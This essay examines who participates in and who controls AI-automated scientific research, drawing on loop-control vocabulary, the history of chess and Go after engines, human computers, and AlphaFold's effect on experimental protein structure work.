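# Who controls automated research, and whether people still take part in it

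## Taking part in research and controlling it

Research automation is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to carry out steps of research in place of a person. These steps include spotting a pattern in data, proposing a hypothesis, designing and running an experiment, analysing the result, revising the explanation and writing up the work. Software may take over one step, such as the analysis, or the whole cycle from question to written result. An AI system that proposes hypotheses, runs the experiments or analyses and writes up the results with little human intervention is often called an "AI scientist".

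When machines take over research work, people may stop taking part in research, stop controlling it, or both. Participation means people doing research work themselves, paid or unpaid. Control means the power to decide which questions to pursue, who gets scarce resources, and what to accept or release. Long before AI, people could have one without the other. A technician may spend years running tests that someone else designed, and the official who approves money for a telescope may never use one.

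*Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) describes physics experiments that people carry out but did not fully design. Mario Krenn's group writes programs that search for new experimental setups, such as a way to entangle photons (put particles of light into a linked quantum state) or a more sensitive detector of gravitational waves. Physicists had been unable to find some of these setups themselves, and laboratories have built many of them. People choose the goal and decide whether to build a setup, but no person chooses how the equipment is arranged, and working out why it works usually takes people weeks. The group later wrote another program, Theseus, which represents quantum-optics setups as graphs and prunes them until a person can usually see at once why they work.

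The reverse case, in which people decide what work should be done but don't do it themselves, is common at AI companies. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model, and someone has to monitor it for faults. At OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, researchers delegate much of this monitoring to agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the agents complete 79% of these monitoring jobs without help.

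### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the usual vocabulary for human control over machines comes from the debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons into three kinds. A weapon with a human in the loop uses force only on a human command. A weapon with a human on the loop selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can override it. A weapon with the human out of the loop acts with no human input. Current usage is looser. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, a law article about the US Department of Defense, notes that "in the loop" generally means some direct human involvement, which is broad enough that it could include almost any machine a person switches on.

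A stricter test is what happens if the person does nothing. If the work stops, the person is in the loop. If it continues and the person could step in, the person is on the loop. If it continues and nobody could step in, people are out of the loop.

Suppose a biology laboratory wants a compound that slows the growth of one kind of tumour cell. An AI system reads the literature, picks 50 candidates and sends them to a robot, which tests them overnight. In the morning the system analyses the results and picks 50 more. Now suppose the head of the laboratory goes away for 30 days and answers no messages.

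- In the loop: the system needs approval for each batch. The head comes back to a list of 50 compounds and no new data.
- On the loop: each batch starts at midnight unless someone cancels it. The head comes back to 1,500 tested compounds and the bill for them.
- Out of the loop: the same 1,500 tests have run, nobody had the means to cancel any of them, and the system may already have posted a paper.

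Claude Science, a research workbench that the AI company Anthropic launched in June 2026, puts the scientist in more than one of these positions. According to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Science, Anthropic's new AI tool built for researchers?*, it drafts a plan, requests permission before it uses new computing resources, and lets the user review or revoke any decision before it submits a job. The scientist is therefore in the loop for the use of computing power. Between those checkpoints, the software can carry out long stretches of analysis from a short instruction, with the scientist on the loop at most.

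Saying that a project "has a human in the loop" therefore means very little unless one names the decision. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military uses of AI, gives the example of an air-to-air missile. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and launches the missile, which then finds its own way to the target. A human is in the loop for the launch but not for the guidance. In the tumour project, likewise, a person could be in the loop for submitting the paper, on the loop for the nightly batches and out of the loop for each line of the analysis.

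Approval can also be a formality. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous even with a human on the loop if the supervision was too limited to matter, and cited a US Army lawyer, Jeffrey Thurnher, who warned against the operator being "merely a rubber stamp". A scientist who clicks "approve" on 50 compounds every evening, with no time to read the reasons, passes the do-nothing test because the robot would stand idle without the click. Passing the test means that the scientist can stop the work, but not that they would know when to stop it.

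A person can hold a veto over a research project and contribute nothing else to it. An opinion piece in Newsday argues that AI systems should verify and strengthen science that people produce, rather than people verifying what autonomous AI produces. Under this "AI in the loop" arrangement, people still take a large part in the research, and AI checks their work.

### The points where someone decides

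Control over research is spread over several decisions, and different parties usually hold them.

| Point of control | What someone decides there | Who usually holds it in ordinary science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of question | What to study | The lead researcher, within what funders or an employer will support |
| Access to models and compute | Who may use which AI systems, and how much computing power | Universities and public computing centres for compute; the developers for most leading AI models |
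| Laboratory time | Whose experiment runs | The head of the laboratory, or a committee where many groups share an instrument |
| Funding | Which people and projects get money | Public agencies, charities and companies |
| Peer review | Whether a finding is sound enough to publish | Journal editors, on the advice of other researchers |
| Release of results | When others see a result, and how much of it | The authors, or their employer in company and military research |

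The spread of control matters because a researcher refused at one point can often try elsewhere, as when one journal rejects a paper and another accepts it. AI can weaken this protection if a single company comes to control several points at once, and there are small signs of that already. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* announces free access to the company's leading models for 100,000 researchers at selected institutions. OpenAI's stated reason is that the benefits of such models should not be concentrated in a few companies and rich laboratories. The offer is generous, but it leaves a company to decide which institutions qualify. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic lancia Claude Science* (2026) reported that Anthropic offered to support up to 50 projects, mainly doctoral and postdoctoral work in biomedicine, with credits of up to $30,000 each.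 The total is at most $1.5 million, which is tiny beside a public research budget, but it makes the owner of the model a funder too.

Those who already control research may also change what they expect from researchers. In *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, a survey of autonomous discovery systems, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) suggest that funders may come to assess teams of people and agents instead of the fixed plans they assess now, and that journals may require the full record of an agent's work, including its reasoning logs, code and tool use. They picture laboratories as "human-on-the-loop" hubs, each coordinating many agents.

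### Humphreys's hybrid and automated scenarios

Many writers on automated science start from a distinction that the philosopher Paul Humphreys drew. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2008) separates a hybrid scenario, in which people deal with science that machines carry out at least in part, from an automated scenario, in which science is completely automated. Humphreys expected the hybrid scenario to last for the near term and confined the paper to it.

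The hybrid and automated scenarios differ in whether science has to accommodate human minds. In the hybrid scenario, people still have to read the models, equations and images that computers work with, so scientists build them as a compromise between what suits the machine and what a person can follow. In the automated scenario, this compromise is unnecessary, and an account of how science works could leave out human abilities.

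The hybrid scenario already raises what Humphreys named the anthropocentric predicament, the question of how people can understand and evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities. One source of the difficulty is what he calls epistemic opacity. A process is opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not then know every element of it that is relevant to whether to trust the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person, given the kind of being they are, could never know them all. On this view, most computer simulations are essentially opaque to people because they involve too many steps, run too fast, for any person or group to retrace. Humphreys dates this situation to the 1940s, when scientists first ran such calculations on electronic computers. Opacity also affects control, because a referee who cannot follow how a result came about has to judge it in some other way,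 perhaps by testing the output, or accept it unchecked.

Humphreys's distinction is about participation, meaning who carries out the science, and it leaves open who controls it. People could do none of the research and still decide what the machines should study and how much to spend on it, or they could do a great deal of the research in a hybrid science on questions that somebody else picked. Writers on the subject often conflate participation and control. *More-than-human science*, an essay in the magazine Aeon, describes the automated scenario as one where computers take over science completely, and observes of the present that "we humans still call the shots". King's College London's *AI could soon run science itself, researchers suggest* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Hector Zenil on systems that will "do science without a scientist in the loop", and adds that scientists may then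 no longer be in control. Yet the same researchers think the most realistic outcome is one in which people guide the goals and judge what the results are worth, which means people would still have control.

Between Humphreys's two scenarios there is a lot of room, and Wei and colleagues divide it into levels. At the lowest, AI is a specialised tool that makes predictions inside a project that people run. At the next, an agent receives a goal from a person and takes a sequence of actions *a*₀, …, *a*_T to reach it. The sequence ends at step *T*, and control returns to the scientist. At the third level the agent looks for the policy π (its rule for choosing the next action) that maximises

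E [ Σ γᵗ · I(Hₜ ; sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ], summed from t = 0 to infinity.

Here Hₜ is the set of hypotheses under study at step *t*, sₜ is what the agent knows at that point, aₜ is what it does, and I is the information it gains about the hypotheses. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later gains less weight. The sum has no last step, so the formula includes no point at which the work returns to a person. The agent's actions can also change Hₜ, which means that it revises its own questions as it works. Wei and colleagues still have people set broad directions and evaluate discoveries at this level, but the formula does not include that role, so someone has to add it separately. Their fourth level, which they treat as a future prospect, is a system that invents new instruments, methods and theoretical frameworks.

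In late 2026 people and AI share the work of research, and AI's part is large but very uneven. AI systems proved major theorems during the year, and OpenAI's agents finished an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, twice the share in March. Most scientists use AI more modestly. *Масштабы и направления использования ИИ российскими учеными* (CNews, 2026) reports that 85% of 1,209 Russian researchers surveyed in May 2026 used AI in their work, most often to find information, handle the literature and translate. *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT* (Al Bayan, 2026) describes OpenAI's analysis of 580,000 messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT during the year. More than half of the messages concerned reading and writing, though over two thirds of the academics had also used ChatGPT to come up with or improve research ideas.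 These academics had signed up for a free programme, so they were probably keener on AI than their colleagues. Figures like these don't measure how much research happens without people.

### Four questions for every case

Four questions help to analyze any field that machines have entered, whether it is a game, a branch of mathematics or a company's laboratory.

A cheaper source of answers can leave a research field with no people in it if the answers were all that people valued. This may not happen if they wanted to see a person produce the answer, or to understand it themselves.

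An account of who still takes part in research should include unpaid people and describe what participants now do, because a field can keep its people while their work changes completely.

Once ideas or proofs become easy to produce, something else becomes scarce, perhaps computing power, laboratory time, data or experts' attention, and whoever owns it gains influence over everyone who needs it.

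Who can say no? This is the do-nothing test applied to each point of control in turn, along with the worry about rubber stamps.

A pilot project from spring 2026 gives clear answers to all four questions. Anthropic let three outside research institutions design and run their own studies of how people use its AI model, Claude. The project produced independent knowledge about the use of AI, which the company's own publications could not fully supply because they often address the company's questions. Outside researchers took part and chose what to ask. The scarce input was the record of real conversations, which Anthropic owned. Anthropic could also say no, since Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that it kept the raw data, ran the analyses on its own computers and reviewed every output before releasing it.

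## Chess and Go after machines surpassed people

Machines have played chess better than people for about two decades, and Go for about one. Both games have records of serious play going back generations, so the effects are easier to trace than in most kinds of work.

### Deep Blue and the fear that chess would fade

In 1985, the year he became world champion, Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at the same time and beat them all. In 1996 he narrowly won a match against Deep Blue, a supercomputer that IBM had built for chess. IBM doubled its processing power, and Kasparov lost the rematch in 1997. Kasparov (2010) writes in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that the machine examined 200 million positions a second and won by brute calculation, with nothing resembling human intuition. He wanted a third match, but the decision was IBM's, and the company closed the project once it had its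 publicity.

Before the match, commentators expected a defeat to diminish chess as a pursuit. Morris (2016), in *How Computers Made Humans Better at Chess*, quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who said the progress of computers was "taking away from the complexity of what we really ...". Kasparov remembers many predictions that people would lose interest in chess, and others that a computer would solve it. The usual consolation was that people still run races although cars are faster. Kasparov thought this a bad comparison, because cars don't help people run, whereas chess programs (known as engines) change how well people play.

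Kasparov says people and computers were real rivals at chess only from 1994 to 2004, because computers were too weak before then and too strong afterward. By 2010, a $50 program for a home computer could easily beat most grandmasters, the holders of the highest title in chess.

### Teams of people and engines

In 1998 Kasparov and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which each could consult a chess engine. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov said that he had been better at calculating than Topalov and that the engines removed this advantage.

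A larger trial followed in 2005, when the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest computers playing alone. A strong player with a fairly weak laptop beat Hydra, a chess supercomputer. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers, who beat grandmasters with better equipment because they were good at getting their engines to analyze the right positions deeply. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong player with a machine but a worse process. Teams of people and machines became known as centaurs, and many writers took them as a model for how people would work with AI in general.

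The measured advantage of centaurs was less clear than the story suggests. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, compares 850 performances from eight freestyle tournaments held between 2005 and 2008 with almost the same number by computers alone. Regan used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate the moves. When he ranked performances by how often a player chose the move Stockfish rated best, freestyle teams filled 85 of the top 100 places. When he ranked them by the average size of errors, the teams did slightly worse than the computers.

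In centaur chess, a person plays with the help of chess programs. According to the economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), the person usually contributed by deciding which program to trust when two disagreed, rather than through chess judgement. Cowen had promoted the centaur idea in an earlier book, but in 2024 he wrote that engines had for years been too strong for the strategy to make sense. A program now chooses between the programs. Starting with AlphaZero, the chess program of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, researchers combined up to ten systems, each trained for a different strategy. When one approach got stuck, the program switched to another, and the combination played better than AlphaZero alone.

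### Correspondence chess, where engines are legal

The best long-run evidence on what a person adds to an engine comes from correspondence chess, in which players may think about a move for days or weeks. They once sent moves by post and now use a server. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them consult engines freely because the programs are so strong and policing players is practically impossible, according to The Washington Times (2016). Leonardo Ljubicic, then the new world champion, told the paper that nobody could achieve a significant result without engines and databases.

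Draws have gradually become the usual result in the world championship finals. The figures up to the 32nd final come from CCLA, an American correspondence chess organisation, and those for the 33rd come from *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025).

| Final | Years | Games counted | Share drawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 85 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 120 | 43.3% |
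| 16th | 1999–2004 | 136 | 54.4% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 105 | 67.6% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 136 | 74.3% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 136 | 92.6% |

Even these figures overstate how often anyone wins by playing better. The 32nd final had 17 decisive games, but one player lost 13 of his 16, and The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) says he seemed to have forfeited nearly all of them in satisfactory positions. By the magazine's count, the 120 games without him produced one ordinary win. In the 33rd final, all ten wins came because a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov, died during the event. The other 16 finalists drew all 120 games among themselves, and ten players shared the title. The 34th final was 54% complete in August 2026, and *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) gives the result so far as "all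 in draws!"

People may still contribute something even when the draw rate is high. Chess played without mistakes probably ends in a draw, so two people who each improved on their engines could draw every game. The direct test would match a champion's whole set-up against a beginner who enters the moves of the same engine, running on the same hardware. Draw rates are weaker evidence, but they show that nobody at this level contributes enough to win.

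Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd title, rejects the idea that the best computers simply prevailed. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he argues that his new moves and long manoeuvres were "computer checked but human inspired and directed". *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) gives a good example, a 2017 win against the Russian correspondence champion that depended on his 12th move. People and machines had both overlooked the move because it seems at first to lose a piece.

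His own account of the 2020–2022 final supports him much less. Neural-network engines, which learn to evaluate positions from examples, had arrived by then. In one game Edwards devised a four-step plan that he believed the engines could not find. He manoeuvred for dozens of moves to provoke a single pawn advance, but the next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. The game was drawn. He won the title with 14 draws and two wins, one because of an opponent's clerical error and the other against the player who was forfeiting. Edwards calls this kind of slow manoeuvring perhaps the main hope left for humans.

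A correspondence chess player is still in the loop by the do-nothing test, because no move goes out until a person sends it. But players at the top level now do little that affects the result.

Some people still enjoy correspondence chess. Entries for the preliminary round of the world championship rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026. But Tani could not find 17 qualified players willing to play in the 34th final, which started with 15. Lockwood's *ICCF Services Director's Report to Congress* (2025) estimates the market at "no more than a few thousand worldwide" and lists proposals to abolish prize money and raise entry fees by half.

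In many correspondence tournaments, around 98% of games are draws, so the ordinary tiebreaks no longer separate the players. Organisers are also trying to distinguish between draws when scoring them. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) announced a tournament of 13 strong players to test a scoring system by the retired physicist Venceslav Rutar. The system splits the points from a draw 3–1 in favour of a player who finishes with more material, and 2–2 if neither does.

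### Chess between people

Ordinary chess, in which people play each other without help, has grown, but figures from US Chess, the American federation, show that the growth was uneven. The figures come from US Chess (2023), which supplies the comparison with 1983, and from two of the federation's annual reports, *Promotional Memberships Report* (2023) and *Promotional Memberships Report* (2025).

| Date | Members of US Chess |
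| --- | --- |
| 1983 | about 52,000 |
| February 2020 | 94,948 |
| April 2021 | 51,777 |
| May 2022 | 55,266 |
| May 2023 | 106,073 |
| February 2024 | 117,716 |

Membership in early 2020 was more than 80% above its 1983 level, even though engines had overtaken people in between, so there was no lasting collapse after Deep Blue. This doesn't show that engines caused the growth. Engines also cannot explain the swings since 2020, because they were far stronger than any person throughout that period.

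Federation membership fell because the pandemic stopped in-person tournaments. It is harder to tell how much each cause contributed to the recovery. Netflix released *The Queen's Gambit*, a popular drama about a chess prodigy, in October 2020, and many people took up online chess while they were stuck at home. But membership was still near its low in May 2022 and almost doubled over the following year, which fits the return of tournaments better than the series' release. The new online players may also have taken a while to join a club.

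Some of the growth came earlier. In Quartz's *Why the chess community actually grew when computers learned to play*, Tobi Lütke, the head of the software company Shopify, cites World Chess Federation (FIDE) figures that the number of active professional players nearly doubled between 2009 and 2014 and open tournaments rose by 37%. The internet was also spreading in those years, giving people opponents at any hour.

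The online numbers are much larger and harder to interpret. Chess.com, the biggest playing site, grew from 100 million registered accounts at the end of 2022 to 250 million in early 2026. This running total includes people who signed up and never returned. The number of games played is a better sign of activity. *State of Chess* (2026) reports 23,035,551 games on the site on 17 February 2026, excluding games against programs. *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* links a boom in Indian participation in 2024 to Gukesh Dommaraju, the Indian grandmaster who that year became the youngest world champion in history. It made no difference to his fans that he could not have beaten a good engine.

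Engines helped chess indirectly. A child in a country with few coaches can now practise at home against a world-class opponent. Bobby Fischer's 1958 record as the youngest grandmaster, at 15, stood until 1991, and by Kasparov's count players broke it 20 times over the next two decades. Engines also made chess easier to watch, because viewers can see from a number on the screen who is ahead in a game they could not judge for themselves. Steinar Gunderson, who built a popular site for following Magnus Carlsen's games, told The New Atlantis, an American magazine, that televised chess in Norway depended on both a Norwegian champion and computer analysis.

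Chess prizes are larger when people play without engines. Carlsen won $250,000 for first place at the 2025 Esports World Cup. An ICCF correspondence event that ran from 2024 to 2026 and allowed engines offered its winner €900, though its games were almost certainly closer to perfect.

### Go after AlphaGo

Computers took longer to surpass people at Go than at chess because Go has far more possible moves and no simple way to tell who is ahead. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean who had won 18 international titles, by four games to one in Seoul. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to many commentators but turned out to be strong. Lee won the fourth game with a move to which the program had assigned a very low probability. In 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0.

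Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, there would be an entity that nobody could defeat. He was also in a long dispute with the Korean professional association, so AI may not have been the only reason. Later interviews still suggest that it was one of them. In 2024 he told The New York Times that he had stopped enjoying the game. He had valued being the best at Go, which was no longer possible. Most other professionals kept playing and studied the machines.

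Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and Griffiths (2023) measured the effect on their play in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, which analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each position, they used a modern Go program to estimate the chance of winning after the professional's move and after the move the program would have chosen. They judged the human decision to be better when the gap was smaller. The comparison required 58 billion simulated game patterns. They also recorded when a player made a move that had not appeared in the same situation in any earlier game.

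Decision quality changed little for decades and then rose clearly after superhuman programs appeared. In the same years, new moves became more common and more closely associated with good decisions. Professionals seem to have dropped some inherited habits and explored more widely.

This is good evidence of a change, because scores had been flat for a long time before it. But a program sets the standard, so a professional who memorises the opening a program rates highest will score better whether or not they understand it. The study also has no comparison group of professionals who went without AI, and other changes in training at the time could have contributed.

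Better play did not bring more people to Go. Japan's annual *White Paper on Leisure* put the number of people who play Go at roughly 11 million in the early 1980s and at about 2 million around the time of the AlphaGo match, and it has fallen further since. Most of that decline happened while the best programs were still weaker than a good amateur, so machines cannot have caused it. Chess was growing and Go was shrinking when programs surpassed people, and both trends continued. The number of players probably depends more on whether a game attracts young people than on whether a machine can beat them.

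### Who makes the rules

People keep control of human chess and Go mainly by banning computer help during games. FIDE forbids players to use engines, and national federations and the large websites enforce similar rules. In a tournament hall, arbiters can search players and take away their phones. Online, the sites compare a player's moves with an engine's and suspend accounts that match too closely. The method is imperfect and cheating is a constant problem, but the ban works well enough for spectators to believe that people are choosing the moves.

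The ban on engines works in over-the-board chess because a game is short and takes place where somebody can watch. Nobody could supervise correspondence players at home for two years, so the ICCF gave up trying to keep engines out. Lockwood's 2025 report includes a proposal to define a rated event as one that allows computers. The two kinds of chess have almost the same rules on the board, and they diverged because only over-the-board chess could enforce a ban.

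The ban applies only during the game. Beforehand, top players run engines around the clock, and The New Atlantis reports that two elite grandmasters may arrive with the first 15 moves or more already prepared. Judit Polgár, who became a grandmaster at 15, found by the early 2000s that anyone who did not use an engine would fall behind. She called the change a struggle, because she kept learning from the computer that her creative ideas were not necessarily good. No official required players to prepare this way, but those who refused would have lost games.

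Too much computer help also does harm. The French grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave warned players who get used to reading computer analysis that "your brain will not switch on" during a game. Draws between people had been growing more common since 1850, long before engines, and one analysis cited by The New Atlantis found a slight decline since about 1990. Engines still get some of the blame for draws, and all 12 regular games of the 2018 world championship match were drawn, which had never happened before.

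Nobody can control chess by owning an engine, because two of the strongest, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, are free and open-source, and they run well enough on an ordinary computer to beat any person. Kasparov needed IBM's permission for a rematch in 1998, but anyone with a computer can now play these engines without asking a company. Researchers who depend on a company's AI model need that company's permission to use it.

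### Contests and products

People often cite chess as reassurance that humans will keep doing things that machines do better. Lütke argues more generally that there will always be demand for outstanding players and artists, because people admire others who do remarkable things within human limits. The history of chess supports him, at least for chess. Engines play each other all year round at a higher standard than any human match, yet the chess world still watched Carlsen in 2018.

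This is hard to extend to research because chess is a contest. Spectators pay to see a person try to win, and a better move from a machine is no substitute. Top correspondence events have high-quality moves but attract little money. Much research is more like a product. Someone with an infection wants a drug that works, and an engineer who relies on a theorem wants it to be true. Neither loses anything if no person took part in the research.

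A ban also does much less harm in chess. If FIDE keeps engines out of a tournament, the games contain more mistakes, but nobody outside the tournament is worse off. A medical institute that kept AI out of its laboratories might make patients wait longer for treatments, and a rival institute could use AI and publish first. Research also goes on for months in places that no arbiter watches, which makes it more like correspondence chess than tournament chess.

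Correspondence chess can predict only so much, however, because chess has fixed rules, a small set of legal moves and no hidden information. In the comments on avturchin's *Gwern about centaurs*, a reader objected that nobody can easily generalise from such games to the whole range of human endeavours. Gwern replied that Kasparov and Cowen had generalised this way while centaurs (human-computer teams) were winning. Gwern has a point about consistency, but the objection is still right, and it applies to hopeful and gloomy lessons alike. Unlike a chess player, a researcher has to decide what is worth finding out, often with no agreed way to score the answer.

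The contrast between contest and product is also too sharp for much of pure research. People study the early universe or the distribution of prime numbers partly to understand the answer and partly because they enjoy the search, and no patient is waiting for the result. A machine can supply a correct answer without giving them that understanding or enjoyment. Working through a known proof is still worthwhile for a mathematician, just as playing chess is for an amateur whose phone could beat the world champion. The same theorem may be a tool for an engineer and a source of understanding for a mathematician, so the analogy with chess can hold for the mathematician but not for the engineer.

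This is a good reason to expect that some people will keep doing research whatever machines can do, but a weaker reason to expect that they will earn a living from it, since audiences for research are small and most of the money comes from people who want results. The 221 people who entered the 2026 correspondence preliminaries took part because they wanted to, and their federation had been considering charging them more and dropping the prizes.

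## Hand computation, protein structures and game decompilation after automation

Chess audiences want to see a person choose the moves, but the observatories, armies and aerospace laboratories that once paid people to calculate only wanted the numbers, which machines could supply just as well. A biologist who needs the shape of a protein, or a player who wants to run an old console game on a laptop, also has little reason to care who did the work. Machines have taken over much of the work in calculation, protein structure determination and game decompilation, but the people who used to do it have fared very differently across the three fields.

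### Human computers

Until the 1940s a "computer" was usually a person who calculated for a living. Navigators needed tables of the moon's position, and gunners needed tables of how far a shell would fly at each angle. Mathematicians broke the calculations into steps simple enough for people with little training.

In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of new logarithm tables this way. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a small group worked out starting values, and several dozen others did the rest using only addition and subtraction. Square numbers, for example, can be found without multiplying. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7 apart, and each gap is 2 bigger than the last, so the next gap is 9 and the next square is 25. The gaps between logarithms follow such a rule only approximately, so the workers needed new starting values at intervals.

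De Prony's computers took part in the work but had no control over it. Some later computers had more scope. Henrietta Leavitt, one of the women who measured stars on photographic plates at Harvard College Observatory, discovered that the brighter certain pulsating stars are, the longer they take to complete a cycle. Astronomers still use her result to measure distances in space.

During the Second World War, about 200 women at the University of Pennsylvania calculated shell trajectories for the US Army. One trajectory took a skilled person with a desk calculator around 20 hours. ENIAC, the electronic computer that the university unveiled in 1946, could calculate one in about 30 seconds.

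The occupation still disappeared slowly because early machines were rare and expensive. The Langley laboratory in Virginia, which did aeronautical research for the US government, set up a pool of women computers in 1935 and a segregated unit for Black women in 1943. It closed the segregated unit in 1958. By around 1970 few large laboratories employed anyone full-time to calculate by hand, so the change took roughly 25 years.

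The share of the computers who became programmers is much harder to establish. The Army picked six of the women at Pennsylvania, about 3%, to program ENIAC, but others learned to program later. At Langley, Dorothy Vaughan, who had run the segregated unit, learned the programming language FORTRAN and taught it to her staff. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, many of the women computers moved into programming. One of them, Sue Finley, started in 1958 and was still working there 60 years later.

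There is no reliable figure for how many people in the occupation as a whole moved to the new work beside the machines and how many did not. Histories follow the units with good records and the people who stayed, so it is easy to miss a woman who left in 1950 for an office job or to raise children. Many of the wartime jobs would have ended in 1945 even without the machines. The safest conclusion is that the work disappeared and that some of the people who did it moved to the new jobs.

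### What AlphaFold predicts

A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does in a cell and which drugs can attach to it. Laboratories can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but measuring the shape is slow. In the most common method, researchers purify the protein, crystallize it, fire X-rays at the crystal and work out the shape from the pattern the X-rays make. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, estimate that determining a single structure costs $100,000 or more and takes months to years. Researchers have experimentally determined the structures of fewer than 0.1% of known proteins.

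AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind unveiled in late 2020, predicts a protein's shape directly from its amino acid sequence. It compares the sequence with related ones from many other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together from species to species, they probably sit close together in the folded protein, and enough of these pairs narrow down the possible shapes. The program gives a position and a confidence score for every amino acid.

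Since 1994, research groups have competed in a recurring contest to predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. Up to 2016, the winners rarely averaged more than 40 points out of 100. AlphaFold 2 averaged nearly 90, about the level the assessors treated as equivalent to an experimental result. In July 2021, DeepMind released the code and put 365,000 predicted structures online for free, and a year later the collection had passed 200 million. DeepMind left viral proteins out of the collection for safety reasons.

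Experimenters still have plenty to do. AlphaFold typically predicts a protein's default shape, but proteins bend, and a biologist may need to know a protein's shape when it is bound to a particular drug or in salty water. An experimenter can create those conditions and measure the result. Some of AlphaFold's high-confidence predictions are also wrong. Hill and Stein cite a careful comparison of about 100 predictions with experimental structures, in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that the program had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place.

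Automation is taking over some of this remaining work. Most proteins work in groups called complexes, whose shapes AlphaFold 2 could not predict at scale. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* describes a collaboration, including DeepMind and the chip company NVIDIA, that has added almost two million high-confidence predictions of complexes to the public database.

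### Experimental structures since 2021

Researchers who want to publish an experimental structure have to deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, so the yearly counts are unusually complete. The figures up to 2024 come from *Statistics For PDB Structures That Are Deposited And Processed By Year* (2025), by wwPDB, the partnership that runs the archive. The 2025 figures come from *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*, by RCSB PDB, the partnership's American member.

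| Year | Structures deposited | Structures released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 13,049 | 11,056 |
| 2018 | 12,179 | 11,156 |
| 2019 | 13,377 | 11,468 |
| 2020 | 15,436 | 13,983 |
| 2021 (AlphaFold 2 released in July) | 14,573 | 12,569 |
| 2022 | 16,344 | 14,253 |
| 2023 | 17,064 | 14,448 |
| 2024 | 19,322 | 15,296 |
| 2025 | 20,974 | 17,589 |

Experimenters continued to deposit structures, reaching a record in 2025. RCSB PDB counted another 5,306 deposits in the first quarter of 2026, slightly faster than the 2025 pace.

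AlphaFold does not explain the whole increase, though. Deposits rose by 57% between 2019 and 2025, compared with 27% over the previous six years, but cryo-electron microscopy was spreading at the same time. In this technique, researchers freeze a protein and image it with electrons, so they don't need a crystal. Electron microscopy produced 45% of the structures deposited in 2025 and more than half of those deposited in early 2026. The raw counts also include batches in which one team deposits hundreds of nearly identical structures on the same day.

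Hill and Stein removed those batches, along with Covid-19 proteins and anything that was not a protein, which left 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and March 2024. Among these, the rate of deposits hardly changed after July 2021. Papers reporting experimental structures also kept appearing at the same rate, including in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of the period, more than 60% of new deposits used data collected after AlphaFold's release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects.

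The way people did the experiments did change. An X-ray pattern does not reveal a structure directly, so most researchers start from the known structure of a similar protein and adjust it until it fits their data. This shortcut, called molecular replacement, used to require that somebody had already solved a similar protein by experiment. As a rule of thumb, "similar" means sharing at least 30% of the sequence. Before AlphaFold, researchers used the shortcut about 40 percentage points more often on proteins with such a relative than on proteins without one. By early 2024 the gap was under 10 points. AlphaFold's predictions were filling in for the missing relatives. When researchers used the shortcut on a protein with no solved relative and named their starting structure, it was an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time, compared with about 10% for other proteins.

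I find the timing of this change hard to explain without AlphaFold, but it doesn't show that all the continuing experiments are worth their cost.

Hill and Stein point out that many of these experimenters have permanent posts and may simply prefer the work they trained for. The experimenters still publish in leading journals, which counts against this explanation, though the journals' editors and referees come from the same profession.

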